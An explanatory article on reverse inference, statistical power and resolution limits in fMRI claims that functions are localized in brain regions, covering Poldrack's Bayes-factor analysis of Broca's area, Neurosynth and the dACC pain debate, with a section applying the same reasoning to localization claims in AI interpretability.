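# Reverse inference and resolution limits in fMRI claims of localized function, and their recurrence in AI interpretability

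## What does an fMRI study measure, and when does it claim that a function is localized?

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records changes in blood oxygen throughout the brain while a person lies in a scanner and performs a task. Since the early 1990s, researchers have used it to argue that particular mental functions, such as recognising faces or understanding sentences, belong to particular brain regions. Critics of these claims of localized function have two main worries. The first is reverse inference, which means concluding from activity in a region that the person was engaged in a certain mental process. The second is limited resolution, since the scanner pools the activity of a great many neurons and many analyses then average over people whose brains differ. Researchers in AI interpretability, who try to explain what artificial neural networks do from their internal workings,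 now make similar claims, that a capability of a network sits in particular components, and these claims raise the same questions.

### From neurons to the BOLD signal

An fMRI scanner detects the firing of neurons indirectly, through its effect on oxygen in the blood. Active neurons use more oxygen, which the brain does not store, and within seconds nearby vessels deliver more blood. Hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, distorts the scanner's magnetic field once it has given up its oxygen, which weakens the signal from that spot. As *The Relationship Between Local Field Potentials and the Blood-Oxygenation-Level Dependent MRI Signal* explains, the extra blood lowers the concentration of this oxygen-poor hemoglobin, so the signal rises. This is called the BOLD ("blood oxygenation level-dependent") signal.

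Extra oxygen use alone would lower the BOLD signal. The signal rises only because blood flow increases by more than the neurons need. In *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025) measured all three during mental arithmetic. In the regions where the BOLD signal rose, oxygen use increased by 3.1%, blood flow by 6.5%, and the BOLD signal by 0.37%.

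Neural events follow one another within milliseconds, but the blood response that fMRI measures lags the neurons by seconds, as *Simultaneous EEG-fMRI* notes. The signal also reflects some kinds of neural activity more than others. *Visualizing advances in the future of primate neuroscience research* reviews experiments that combined fMRI with direct recordings from the brain. In these experiments, the BOLD signal mostly followed activity around the synapses, meaning incoming signals and local processing. It sometimes stayed strong where neurons had stopped firing, so a region that appears active may be receiving input without sending output.

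A change in the BOLD signal may not even show whether oxygen use rose or fell. Epp and colleagues scanned 40 people who did arithmetic, recalled events from their own lives, performed a simple control task, and rested. They took ordinary BOLD scans and also mapped blood flow and the fraction of oxygen that the tissue extracts from the blood. Multiplying these two by the oxygen content of arterial blood gives oxygen use. When arithmetic was compared with the control task, oxygen use moved in the opposite direction to the BOLD signal in 31% of the places where BOLD had risen and in 66% of those where it had fallen. Across the tasks, the figure was about 40%. A standard model of the blood response allows for such reversals, since a 23% rise in oxygen use with only a 5% rise in flow would lower the BOLD signal by 1.3%.

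The 40% figure is in dispute. *Opposing BOLD signals and oxygen metabolism largely arise from statistical uncertainty*, a 2026 preprint, reanalysed the same data. Epp and colleagues had labelled each location by the typical change across the group, regardless of how much individuals varied. The reanalysis first tested whether the change in oxygen use could be distinguished from zero, and in 77.2% of locations it could not. Where BOLD had risen, oxygen use changed reliably in the same direction in 26.0% of locations and in the opposite direction in 0.4%. Where BOLD had fallen, it changed reliably in the same direction in 1.7% and in the opposite direction in 14.6%. The preprint's reviewers were largely favourable, but one objected that the 77.2% might include places where oxygen use truly did not change, and another wondered whether the reanalysis had computed the changes in a noisier way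 than the original.

Both sides thus find falling BOLD signals hard to interpret. *Task-evoked deactivations*, which tracked glucose with a radioactive tracer, also found that glucose use rose during a task in regions where the BOLD signal was flat or falling. A rise in BOLD looks like a reasonable, though noisy, sign that tissue is working harder, but a fall doesn't reliably show that it is working less.

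### From the signal to a brain map

A test that language researchers use constantly illustrates the remaining steps. A participant reads sentences ("The speech that the politician prepared was too long for the meeting") and then strings of pronounceable nonwords ("las tuping cusarists fick"), one word or nonword at a time. Tuckute, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network*, gave 24 adults the usual version, with 450 milliseconds per word, and a faster one with 200. In the usual version, each 18-second block contains three 12-word sentences or three nonword strings. A run has sixteen blocks and five rest periods, and lasts just under six minutes.

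During the run the scanner returns a separate value for each voxel, a small box of tissue that in this study measured 2 mm along each side. It does so every two seconds, so each voxel ends up with a series of roughly 175 readings. The analysis software then builds two predicted series, one for a voxel that responds to sentences and one for a voxel that responds to nonwords. Each steps up during the relevant blocks and is smeared and delayed to match the sluggish blood response. The software finds the weights, β(sentences) and β(nonwords), that best fit the two predictions to the actual readings. The difference between the weights is the contrast, and dividing it by its standard error gives a t-value:

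t = [β(sentences) − β(nonwords)] / standard error

A large t means that the voxel responded more to sentences than to nonwords by a margin that noise would seldom produce.

A contrast is the response to one condition minus the response to another, so a change in either response can change the contrast. Tuckute and colleagues found that the fast version increased the difference between responses to sentences and nonwords in the language regions by 0.723 units. About three fifths of that increase (0.430) came from a weaker response to nonwords, the control condition, and the rest (0.293) came from a stronger response to sentences.

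The choice of control condition also determines what the contrast measures. Nonwords look like words and take the same time to read, so the subtraction should cancel the response to seeing letters on a screen. According to *The Extended Language Network*, the ​remaining response reflects word retrieval, building sentence structure and combining meanings, with some sensitivity to the sounds within words. "Language" here therefore refers to several operations. Sentences and nonwords can also differ in effort. Tuckute and colleagues found that the Multiple Demand network, a set of regions that respond to many kinds of difficult tasks, responded more to nonwords than to sentences at normal speed. When each word was shown for 250 milliseconds less, that difference vanished, so the same subtraction picked up different things at the two speeds.

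To turn t-values into a picture, the researcher sets a threshold and colours only the voxels above it. Thresholds are usually stated as a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real difference. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* (Ivanova, Mineroff and colleagues, 2021) used p < 0.001 for each voxel in its language maps of 220 healthy people, without correcting for the number of voxels. Some correction is needed because, if a researcher tests 100,000 voxels at that threshold, about 100 will pass even if none has a real preference. Stricter procedures limit either the chance of any false positive in the whole map or the expected share of false positives among the coloured voxels. None of these procedures shows that an uncoloured voxel did nothing, since it may have fallen just below the threshold.

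Brains differ in size and folding, so before comparing people, researchers use software to warp each brain image to fit a standard template. Tuckute and colleagues used the Montreal Neurological Institute template, in which three coordinates specify each position, and then blurred the images slightly so that each voxel took on some of its neighbours' signal. In a conventional group analysis, the researcher tests every template position across all participants. The published figure shows the patches that pass the threshold, and the researcher names them using an atlas. A patch low on the side of the left frontal lobe is labelled "left inferior frontal gyrus" or, more loosely, "Broca's area".

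Tuckute and colleagues instead used a functional localizer, a short test that finds the region separately in each person. Within each of five broad areas of the left hemisphere, they selected the 10% of voxels with the highest t-values for sentences over nonwords. Even pure noise has a top 10%, so they selected the voxels using one run and measured the response in the other. The preference for sentences held up clearly in the second run, which would not have happened if the voxels had been selected only by chance.

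### Four things that "localized here" can mean

A paper that reports all this may conclude that language is localized in the left inferior frontal gyrus. That conclusion can mean at least four different things, and evidence for one does not support the next.

The most modest claim is that the region is active during the process, and a sound contrast is enough to support it. Ivanova and colleagues showed people drawings of events, some plausible (a cop arresting a criminal) and some not (the criminal arresting the cop). Participants judged plausibility in some blocks and in others reported only whether the picture was drifting left or right. In the 21 people analysed, the language regions, already located in each person with the sentence test, responded more during the plausibility task than during the drift task, even though the pictures contained no words. The language regions are therefore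 active while people work out who is doing what to whom in a drawing.

A region is selective for a process to the extent that its activity is more probable when the process is engaged than when it is not, so a researcher who claims selectivity must also test the region on other processes. Tuckute and colleagues had participants remember locations flashed on a grid, a demanding task without language, and the language regions showed no response above the resting level. They use "selective" to describe response sizes, strong for one task and absent for another, and do not compute probabilities. Their result is good evidence that these regions don't respond to every hard task, but the regions might still respond to tasks that nobody has tried in the scanner. Without the results for the drawings, a researcher who had tested only spatial memory might have called the regions purely linguistic.

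A region may also carry information about a process without responding more strongly to it overall. For example, two kinds of sentence could produce the same average response but different patterns across the region's voxels. To test for this, a researcher can train a classifier on part of the data and check whether it can tell the two kinds apart in the rest, or compare the patterns with those inside a model of the process. *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* uses the second method to compare artificial neural networks with fMRI responses in the language regions, and traces most of the resemblance to the meanings of words. Success with either method shows that a researcher can extract the information from the region, but not that the rest of the brain uses it.

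The strongest claim is that the region is necessary for the process. Ordinary fMRI cannot establish this because it measures the brain without altering it. The evidence has to come from interference with the region, such as brain damage or stimulation that briefly disrupts the tissue. Ivanova and colleagues gave the same drawings to two men with global aphasia, a severe loss of language, whose injuries had destroyed most of the left-hemisphere language regions.

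| | Judging whether a drawing is plausible | Matching a sentence to a drawing |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy people of similar age | 95.7% | 98.3% |
| S.A. | 91.0% | 60.8% |
| P.R. | 84.6% | 46.4% |

Guessing would give about 50% in either task. Both men had largely lost the ability to tell "the cop is arresting the criminal" from its reverse, but they could still see which drawing was odd. So people can understand pictured events without the language regions, even though those regions respond to them. General impairment is unlikely to explain the difference between the tasks, since both used the same drawings. However, there were only two patients, and P.R. scored three standard deviations below the healthy average even when judging the drawings, so the regions may help without being necessary. The injuries were also 14 and 22 years old, long enough for other tissue to have taken over some of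 the regions' function.

All such studies involve reasoning in two directions. Forward inference concerns the probability of activity in a region when a mental process is engaged, P(activity | process). Reverse inference concerns the probability that the process is engaged, given activity in that region, P(process | activity).

The scanning experiments above support forward inference, because the researchers set the task and then measured brain activity. Someone who saw only the scans from the drawing task, and knew these as "the language regions", might conclude that the participants were silently describing the pictures. They may have been, but the regions might just as well respond to the meaning of an event in any form, and the scans alone are not enough to tell which. The two probabilities can differ greatly, and Bayes' rule relates them exactly.

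### The same claims about artificial networks

An artificial neural network, such as the language model behind a chatbot, turns an input into an output through a sequence of steps called layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers. Each position in the list is a unit, often called a neuron, and the number at that position for a given input is the unit's activation. Researchers also study features, which are directions in a layer's activity that combine many units and that they think represent one property of the input. They often find features with a second network called a sparse autoencoder. Ablation means switching off a unit or feature, or replacing its activation with a neutral value, and seeing how the network's behaviour changes.

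A researcher might claim to have localized language in an AI model by feeding it sentences and nonword strings, ranking the units by how much more active they are for the sentences, and calling the top 1% the model's "language units". This contrast shows only that the units are more active for sentences than for nonword strings. To show that they are selective for language, the researcher would have to test them on arithmetic, computer code and whatever else the model can do. Showing that they carry information about a sentence would require a classifier that recovers some property of the sentence from their activations. To show that they are needed for language, the researcher would have to ablate them and check that the model loses its grammar while keeping its other skills.

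Researchers can measure a neural network far better than a scanner can measure a brain, because they can read every activation exactly instead of inferring activity from blood flow. They can also ablate a unit and then restore it, whereas Ivanova and colleagues had to rely on injuries caused by illness. The results still need careful interpretation, because removing 1% of a network's units may harm it whichever units they are. A drop in grammar performance is therefore weak evidence that grammar is localized in the removed units until the researcher has removed an equal number at random and compared the damage.

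## How much does activity in a brain region reveal about the mental process at work?

The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), complained of an "epidemic" of reverse inference in brain imaging papers and tried to measure how much such an inference is worth. He broke it into three steps:

1. In this study, brain area Z was active during task A.
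2. In other studies, area Z was active when people were presumably using mental process X.
3. Therefore, people doing task A were using process X.

Sometimes a paper's main finding depends on reverse inference. In one study that Poldrack discusses, people played a money game in which punishing players who had cheated activated the dorsal striatum, a deep brain structure linked to reward. The researchers inferred that punishing cheats is rewarding. Another team found more activity in the striatum of rats during suckling than in response to cocaine, and concluded that suckling pups is more rewarding. More often, researchers find unexpected activity and explain it by looking up what else activates the region. Poldrack counts his own papers among those that do this.

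The argument has the form "if X, then Z; Z; therefore X", a deductive fallacy called affirming the consequent. Poldrack illustrates this with the weather. Suppose it rains on 20% of days, 30% of days are cloudy, and every rainy day is cloudy. Then it rains on only two thirds of cloudy days. The argument would be valid only if area Z were active when, and only when, process X was at work.

Poldrack did not conclude that researchers should stop. Scientists routinely reason from an effect to its likely cause, which philosophers call abduction, and an argument of this kind can be strong or weak. Its strength depends on how probable X becomes once Z is active, which Bayes' rule gives:

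P(X | active) = P(active | X) × P(X) / [P(active | X) × P(X) + P(active | not X) × P(not X)]

The rule is easier to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.5 means odds of 1.

odds of X after the scan = odds of X before the scan × [P(active | X) / P(active | not X)]

The ratio in brackets, the Bayes factor, expresses the region's selectivity for X. (Poldrack defines selectivity slightly differently, by comparing activity during X with activity across all tasks.) The odds before the scan, or prior odds, depend on the task, since people are more likely to be using language when they read a story than when they tap their fingers. Poldrack notes that a psychologist who infers a mental process from response times faces the same difficulty.

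### Broca's area in 3,222 comparisons

To put numbers into the rule, Poldrack used BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 published papers. He tested the common inference that activity in Broca's area shows people are using language. An earlier study had found a point in the left inferior frontal gyrus that was active when people attended to the sounds of words and to their meanings. Poldrack drew a cube 20 mm wide around that point and counted how many comparisons reported activity inside it.

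| | Active | Not active | Total | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language comparisons | 166 | 703 | 869 | 0.191 |
| All other comparisons | 199 | 2,154 | 2,353 | 0.085 |

Activity was therefore about 2.3 times as common in language studies as in others, based on the unrounded shares. This ratio is the Bayes factor. If a researcher initially thinks a task is as likely to involve language as not, activity in the cube raises the probability that it does from 0.5 to 0.69. Poldrack uses the statistician Harold Jeffreys's convention that a Bayes factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence, between 3 and 10 is moderate, and above 10 is strong.

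Researchers mostly use reverse inference when the task was not designed to involve the process, so the prior should usually be lower than 0.5. With a prior of 0.1, the odds before the scan are 1 to 9. Multiplying by 2.3 gives odds of about 1 to 4, or a probability of 0.20. That is double the prior, but a researcher who concluded that the task involved language would still be wrong four times in five.

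The evidence is so weak because 199 of the 365 comparisons with activity in the cube had nothing to do with language, according to the database. With the same language results, activity would be strong evidence of language processing only if fewer than 2% of the other comparisons had activated the cube, but 8.5% did. A lack of activity would be even weaker evidence against language processing, since most language comparisons showed none either. It would lower a probability of 0.5 only to 0.47.

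### Region size and statistical power

The result also depends on how large a region the researcher considers. Poldrack repeated the search with cubes of four widths around the same point. The last two columns below show the posteriors obtained by applying his Bayes factors to the two priors used above.

| Width of cube | Bayes factor | Probability of language, from a prior of 0.5 | From a prior of 0.1 |
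|---|---|---|---|
| 4 mm | 4.5 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| 12 mm | 2.4 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| 20 mm | 2.3 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| 40 mm | 1.7 | 0.63 | 0.16 |

A larger cube includes more neighbouring tissue with other functions. This matters around Broca's area, where language areas lie next to areas that respond to many kinds of difficult task. Researchers usually use "Broca's area" to mean a large region. In one standard atlas, the part of the left inferior frontal gyrus often called by that name has a volume of 20,104 cubic millimetres, the same as a cube about 27 mm wide, so many published inferences probably have a Bayes factor near the bottom of the table. The Bayes factor of 4.5 for the smallest cube is encouraging but less certain than the others, because fewer comparisons can fall inside a smaller space.

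All these figures are based on classifying each region as active or not, but whether a region passes the threshold for "active" depends partly on the study's statistical power, its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. More participants or longer scans increase power. *An antidote to the imager's fallacy* (2014) argues that this division encourages researchers to call a region selective too early, because it passed the threshold and others did not.

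Gonzalez-Castillo and colleagues (2012) showed how much the division between active and inactive regions depends on statistical power. They scanned a few people many times on one simple visual task and averaged the results, which removed most of the noise. The signal then followed the timing of the task across nearly the whole brain, not just in the few patches that an ordinary study would report.

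Greater statistical power could lower the Bayes factor calculated from Poldrack's counts. Suppose more powerful versions of the same studies found activity in half of the comparisons where the originals found none, both for language and for everything else. The share of active language comparisons would rise from 0.191 to 0.596, and the share of other active comparisons from 0.085 to 0.542. The Bayes factor would fall from 2.3 to 1.1, and a prior of 0.5 would give a posterior of 0.52. If every comparison showed activity in the region, the Bayes factor would be 1 and activity there would be no evidence of language processing.

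More statistical power can also help. If the original studies had mainly missed activity in language tasks, better studies might raise that share to 0.6 and leave the other at 0.085, for a Bayes factor of 7. Gonzalez-Castillo and colleagues' result makes this less likely, since even a simple visual task affected regions with no obvious role in it. A researcher can avoid much of the problem by comparing the sizes of responses instead of counting which pass a threshold. A region that responds faintly to flashing patterns and strongly to sentences is still informative about language, even if a long enough scan would make it "active" for both.

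### Love, disgust and moral emotion

In October 2011, the *New York Times* published "You Love Your iPhone. Literally.", an opinion article by Martin Lindstrom. He had worked with a marketing firm to scan eight men and eight women aged 18 to 25 while they heard or watched an iPhone ringing and vibrating. Lindstrom reported a burst of activity in the insula, a region of cortex that he associated with love and compassion, and concluded that people were not addicted to their phones but loved them. Poldrack replied in a letter that 44 other neuroscientists signed. His *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data* records their objections that as many as one third of all brain imaging studies find activity in the insula, and that in studies of decision making this activity accompanies negative emotions more often than positive ones.

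The figure of one third limits how much Lindstrom could have learned. Bayes' rule can also be written as P(love | active) = P(love) × P(active | love) / P(active). Even if love always activated the insula, dividing by one third would only triple the prior. Someone who put the chance of love at 10% before the scan should have raised it to no more than 30%. Elsewhere, Poldrack's slides give a rate of up to 20% for some voxels in the insula, which would raise the limit to 50%. A 2007 opinion article about voters had drawn almost the opposite conclusion, interpreting insula activity as disgust at a politician.

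Research on moral judgment provides a more serious case, because the researchers had a reason to expect the process they inferred. In 2001, Joshua Greene and colleagues scanned people as they considered moral dilemmas. Some were "impersonal", such as whether to divert a runaway train so that it kills one person instead of five. Others were "personal", such as whether to push a large man off a footbridge to stop the train. The personal dilemmas produced more activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, the posterior cingulate and the angular gyrus. The researchers associated these regions with emotion and inferred that personal dilemmas engage emotion more.

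Their evidence also included response times. People took longer to call a personal violation appropriate than to call it inappropriate, and the pattern was reversed for impersonal dilemmas. Greene and colleagues thought that people who approved of pushing the man had first had to overcome an emotional reaction. In 2006, Poldrack considered this a good way to strengthen a reverse inference, because if the response times reflect emotional conflict, they raise the prior probability that emotion was involved before anyone looks at the scans.

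Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, dispute both parts of the argument. The response times are a sign of emotional conflict only if we already assume that refusing to push is the emotional answer. The regions identified in the scans take part in many processes. Researchers now discuss them as parts of the default mode network, which is usually more active when people rest than when they perform a task. In a more recent study of working memory, activity in this network tracked how much detail people held in mind, not how emotional the experience was. People may simply imagine pushing someone off a footbridge in more detail than pulling a lever.

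Greene and colleagues later developed these results into a theory that emotion drives people to reject such killings, while slower reasoning leads people to accept them. Quinlan and Cohen point out that the 2001 scans compared types of dilemma, not types of answer, so they could not show that people who refused to push were more emotional. In a later study, activity in part of the posterior cingulate, one of the supposed emotion regions, predicted the answer attributed to reasoning. The researchers said this did not necessarily undermine their view, but did count against a simple split between emotion and cognition.

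Evidence from brain damage is also disputed. Six patients with injuries to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobe, approved of personal killings more often than healthy people did. Critics took this as evidence against the theory because they thought the damage included tissue needed for reasoning under the theory. Defenders replied that the injury had removed the emotional reaction, leaving reasoning unopposed. Quinlan and Cohen reject this reply and conclude that the neural support for the theory appears invalid, which is a stronger conclusion than the scans justify. Activity in an unselective region is weak evidence, with a Bayes factor close to 1. A strong prior from other sources could still make the emotional explanation probable, but the scans would add little to it.

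### Can better comparisons rescue the inference?

Several philosophers and scientists have argued that reverse inference works under the right conditions. Hutzler (2014), in *Reverse inference is not a fallacy per se*, proposes calculating the probabilities separately for each task. If the task often involves the process, the prior is higher, and with a prior of 0.9, Poldrack's Bayes factor of 2.3 yields a probability of 0.95. Fixing the task also excludes activity that other tasks would have caused. For example, if the share of non-language comparisons in which the region is active fell from 0.085 to 0.02, the Bayes factor would rise to almost 10, and even a prior of 0.5 would yield a probability of 0.91.

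Only the second of these makes the scan more informative. A researcher who was already 90% sure gains five percentage points from an expensive experiment. Poldrack (2013), in *Is reverse inference a fallacy?*, accepted Hutzler's analysis but replied that "in the wild reverse inference is rarely used within the same task". Researchers usually resort to it when they have a new task and don't know what to expect, as with the ringing phones, so they can't estimate the probabilities from earlier results on that task. He added that he had never thought reverse inference worthless, and that he regretted the phrase "reverse inference fallacy", which had begun to appear in peer reviews.

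The philosopher Edouard Machery would instead drop the prior and consider only how well each hypothesis predicts the activity, as Calzavarini and Cevolani explain in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*. A researcher choosing between two named processes can then ask which makes the activity more probable, without asking how often everything else activates the region. Suppose a region is active in 60% of tasks that involve fear, 10% of those that involve boredom and 50% of all others. Activity there barely favors fear over everything else, with a Bayes factor of about 1.2, but it favors fear over boredom with a Bayes factor of 6.

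Comparing likelihoods suits experiments in which psychologists have good reason to believe that one of two processes must be at work. Otherwise it can mislead, because the activity favours fear over boredom by the same factor of 6 even when the participant is in fact hungry. Philosophers call this the problem of the "best of a bad lot". Lindstrom's article had the same fault, since it considered addiction and love but not the possibility that a ringing phone merely attracts attention. Researchers also need a prior, as well as the likelihoods, to work out how probable either hypothesis is.

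Another response is to use more of the scan than the location of activity. In *Two Kinds of Reverse Inference in Cognitive Neuroscience*, Del Pinal and Nathan distinguish inferences based on location from those based on the pattern of activity. They argue that pattern-based inference, which relies on a trained classifier, avoids the main weakness of location-based inference because the link between pattern and process comes from the same experiment rather than from a varied literature in which every region appears to do many things.

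The gain from using a classifier can be large. *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind*, by the philosopher Daniel Weiskopf, describes one that distinguished painful from harmless heat with 93% sensitivity and 93% specificity. Its Bayes factor is 0.93/0.07, or about 13, which is strong evidence on Jeffreys's scale. That factor compares pain only with harmless heat, and it might be much lower if the alternatives included nausea or grief. Other classifiers are less accurate. One predicted whether people would add or subtract, four seconds before they were aware of having decided, and was right 59% of the time. If it made both kinds of error equally often, its Bayes factor was about 1.4, lower than Poldrack's figure for Broca's area.

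Weiskopf's main objection is that pattern analysis can make reverse inference much better at detecting a mental process without supporting a claim about where the process is localized. He separates predictive reverse inference, which treats brain activity as a reliable sign of a process, from functional reverse inference, which adds that the activity is a sign because the tissue's function is to produce that process. Doctors use the blood protein hemoglobin A1C as a sign of diabetes in the first sense, and such a sign need not contribute to the disease. A classifier might likewise tell two reasoning tasks apart from activity in the motor cortex, because each task requires a different hand movement. Even if it were right every time, that would not show that reasoning takes place in the motor cortex.

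Calzavarini and Cevolani distinguish strong reverse inference, which gives a reason to accept that a process was at work, from weak reverse inference, which only picks out a hypothesis worth testing. They defend the weak form, which Poldrack had already recommended in 2006. A low Bayes factor does little harm in this use, because a researcher with five possible explanations has to start with one of them, and a factor of 2.3 is a reasonable basis for choosing. The problem arises if the researcher then publishes the hypothesis as a finding without testing it.

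### Henson's "forward inference" between theories

Poldrack's article appeared alongside one by the psychologist Richard Henson, who wanted to use scans without having to know what any region does. *Forward inference using functional neuroimaging* (Henson, 2006) gives "forward inference" a different meaning from the one used so far, namely a way to choose between two psychological theories. The researcher finds two conditions that involve different processes according to one theory and the same process according to the other. If the two conditions produce qualitatively different patterns of brain activity, the result supports the first theory, wherever in the brain the differences lie.

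His example is recognition memory. People study a list of words and later say whether they remember seeing a word, with some detail of the occasion, or just know that it was there. According to single-process theories, remembering and knowing differ only in the strength of one kind of memory. According to dual-process theories, they draw on two kinds, recollection and familiarity. Henson and colleagues found that a region in the posterior cingulate was more active when people remembered, and that a region in the right frontal cortex was more active when they just knew. A change in the strength of one kind of memory should not raise activity in one region while lowering it in another, so the result favoured dual-process theories.

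Henson set strict criteria for calling a difference between conditions qualitative. The effect of the conditions must differ reliably between two regions. Two maps that look different are not enough to show this, because a region may miss the threshold in one condition through noise alone. At least one condition must also change activity in both regions in the same direction, relative to a baseline. Otherwise, a single process might be exciting one region and suppressing the other. These criteria give some protection against the problem of power described above, that a very sensitive study will find some difference between almost any two conditions. The method still depends on the assumption that, within one experiment, the same process does not use different regions in different conditions.

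Henson himself reported, however, that the memory result did not settle whether there are two kinds of memory. People who only know that they saw a word may be less sure and so check their answer more carefully. In a second experiment, he and his colleagues asked people how confident they were. The right frontal region was most active when confidence was low, whether people judged the word old or new, so its activity seemed to reflect checking rather than a kind of memory. A theory with a single kind of memory plus a checking process could explain both experiments. Henson concluded that forward inference always depends on which theories the researcher compares. He also said that later studies, including some that controlled for decision processes, had generally favoured two kinds of memory.

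Heit (2015), in *Brain Imaging, Forward Inference, and Theories of Reasoning*, puts this dependence into Bayes' rule by dividing the support for each theory by the support for all of them together:

P(theory 1 | results) = P(results | theory 1) × P(theory 1) / the sum of P(results | theory) × P(theory) over all theories

Suppose a difference between two patterns has a probability of 0.8 under a dual-process theory and 0.1 under a single-process theory, and both theories are equally plausible beforehand. Observing the difference raises the probability of the dual-process theory from 0.5 to 0.89. If a third, equally plausible theory also gives the difference a probability of 0.8, the probability of the dual-process theory after the observation is only 0.47. This resembles Machery's problem of the missing hypothesis, although theories are easier to list than all the mental processes that might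 activate a region.

Heit nevertheless finds the method useful. Four imaging studies compared deductive reasoning, where a conclusion must follow from its premises, with inductive reasoning, where the conclusion is only probable. Three used the same materials for both and changed only the question. All four found somewhat different patterns of brain activity for the two, which counts against theories that people reason the same way in both cases. Heit also notes that the method is lopsided, since a theory that predicts no difference can gain support only when a study fails to find one, and a study may fail because it lacked statistical power.

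Forward and reverse inference both rely on a list of mental processes and a judgment about which tasks involve them. The philosopher Adina Roskies considers reverse inference "overly maligned" and forward inference more problematic than researchers have recognised, according to UC Irvine's announcement of her talk, *Inference in Neuroimaging and the Problem of Cognitive Ontology* (2025). Poldrack's calculation shows how much the result can depend on the list. BrainMap used broad categories such as "language", "attention" and "memory", and somebody had to decide which comparisons belonged to each. A study in which people judge drawings without words would probably not count as language, although Ivanova and colleagues found that such drawings activate the language regions. If 100 of the 199 active comparisons outside the language category had involved silent language, moving them into it would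 raise the Bayes factor from 2.3 to 6.2. This is an extreme case, because it relabels only active comparisons, but it changes the Bayes factor more than shrinking the cube from 40 mm to 4 mm did.

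## Can a database of thousands of studies say what a region is for?

Poldrack's estimate about Broca's area relied on people who had sorted BrainMap's comparisons into categories by hand. In 2011 Tal Yarkoni, Poldrack and three colleagues introduced Neurosynth, a program that does the sorting automatically. By June 2015 it covered 10,903 studies, and anyone could type a word such as "pain" into its website and get a brain map. With so many studies, researchers could compare hundreds of mental processes at once and look for the one that best explains activity in a region. The best-known attempt, on the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, led to a public dispute in which Yarkoni told two psychologists that Neurosynth supported none of their main conclusions.

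### How Neurosynth turns articles into maps

Imaging articles usually contain a table that lists the peak of each active patch as three template coordinates. Neurosynth copies these coordinates and treats every voxel within a set distance of a peak as active in that study, and every other voxel as inactive. The resulting data leave out the sizes of the responses and everything below each study's statistical threshold.

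The program also classifies studies by counting words. If "pain" appears often enough in an article's text, the program labels the study a pain study, and nobody checks whether the participants felt pain.

For each word and each voxel, Neurosynth then sorts all the studies into a two-by-two table. The table below uses the database's real 2015 totals for "pain", but the numbers of studies reporting activation are invented.

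| | Active at this voxel | Not active | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies that use "pain" | 82 | 328 | 410 |
| All other studies | 525 | 9,968 | 10,493 |

The forward map uses the top row, where 20% of pain studies report activity at the voxel. It shows where this share is higher than it would be if the reported peaks were spread evenly across the brain's grey matter. The reverse map compares this 20% with the 5% in the bottom row, testing whether the word and the activity occur together more often than expected by chance. It gives the result as a z-score, the difference divided by its standard error. Here z is about 13, and anything above 3.1 would be rare by chance.

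Neurosynth can also calculate the probability that a study uses the word, given activity at the voxel. The left-hand column gives 82 out of 607, or 13.5%. That figure is low partly because few of the articles concern pain. Yarkoni and his colleagues set the prior for every word to 0.5 so that users could compare rare words with common ones. With that prior, the same table gives a probability of 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05), or 80%.

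### The case for pain

The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex (dACC) is a strip of cortex on the inner surface of each brain hemisphere, just above the thick band of fibres that joins the two. Researchers had linked it to executive control (keeping behaviour directed at a goal), to conflict between possible responses, to noticing salient events and to pain. Supporters of each view could cite many studies in which their favoured process activated the region. Lieberman and Eisenberger (2015), in *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain*, objected that this evidence was all forward inference and could not show what activity in the dACC means.

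The analysis began with 21 words from the four accounts. In the forward maps, every word produced at least some reliable activity in the dACC, as the literature would suggest. In the reverse maps, almost all of that activity disappeared, and only the maps for "pain", "painful" and "noxious" still covered most of the region.

Lieberman and Eisenberger then compared "pain", "executive", "conflict" and "salience" at eight evenly spaced points along the midline of the dACC. Pain was significant at seven points, conflict at one, and the other two at none. They used a fairly lenient threshold to give the rival words a better chance, and under Neurosynth's usual stricter threshold only pain remained significant. The highest z-score for pain was 11.98. By comparison, "visual" reached 13.30 in the visual cortex and "memory" 10.41 in the hippocampus, two links that few researchers dispute. The z-scores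 for "executive", "conflict" and "salience" did not exceed 6.67 anywhere in the brain.

They also searched all of the several hundred psychological terms in the database for the one with the highest z-score at each of the eight points. "Pain" ranked first at six points and second to "clinically" at another. At the last point, the top term was "chronic pain".

Lieberman and Eisenberger argued that part of the earlier confusion came from researchers mislabelling the region. When they mapped the term "dACC", the peak lay above the dACC, in the supplementary motor area or the neighbouring pre-supplementary motor area. "Anterior cingulate" gave the same result. Seven other anatomical terms, including "amygdala" and "hippocampus", all peaked where they should. If many articles call activity in the motor areas "dACC", some findings about conflict and control belong to those areas. The 2011 Neurosynth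 article had reported that the dACC was not selective for pain, emotion or working memory, but according to Lieberman and Eisenberger, its dACC coordinates were also too high.

In six MRI studies, about 72% of participants had an extra fold, the paracingulate sulcus, in at least one hemisphere. This fold extends the cingulate cortex upwards. Neurosynth has no data on individual folding, so some of the supposedly mislabelled activity may have been in the cingulate after all. Lieberman and Eisenberger thought this unlikely, and noted that pain would still dominate the lower part of the region, which everyone has.

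The claim mattered to them because in 2003 they had inferred from activity in the dACC that social rejection shares mechanisms with physical pain. Their 2015 article ends with a broader proposal, which they call speculative, that the dACC responds to threats to lasting survival goals, such as avoiding injury or staying connected to other people. The motor areas above it would handle temporary goals, such as not pressing a button when an X appears.

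### Why a large z-score can go with a small probability

Within days of publication, Yarkoni (2015) replied in *No, the dorsal anterior cingulate is not selective for pain*. He accepted that parts of the dACC might be preferentially associated with pain, but not that the region was selective for it. Lieberman and Eisenberger responded on Lieberman's blog, and Yarkoni (2015) replied again in *Still not selective*, a post of more than 20,000 words, much of it quoted from their response.

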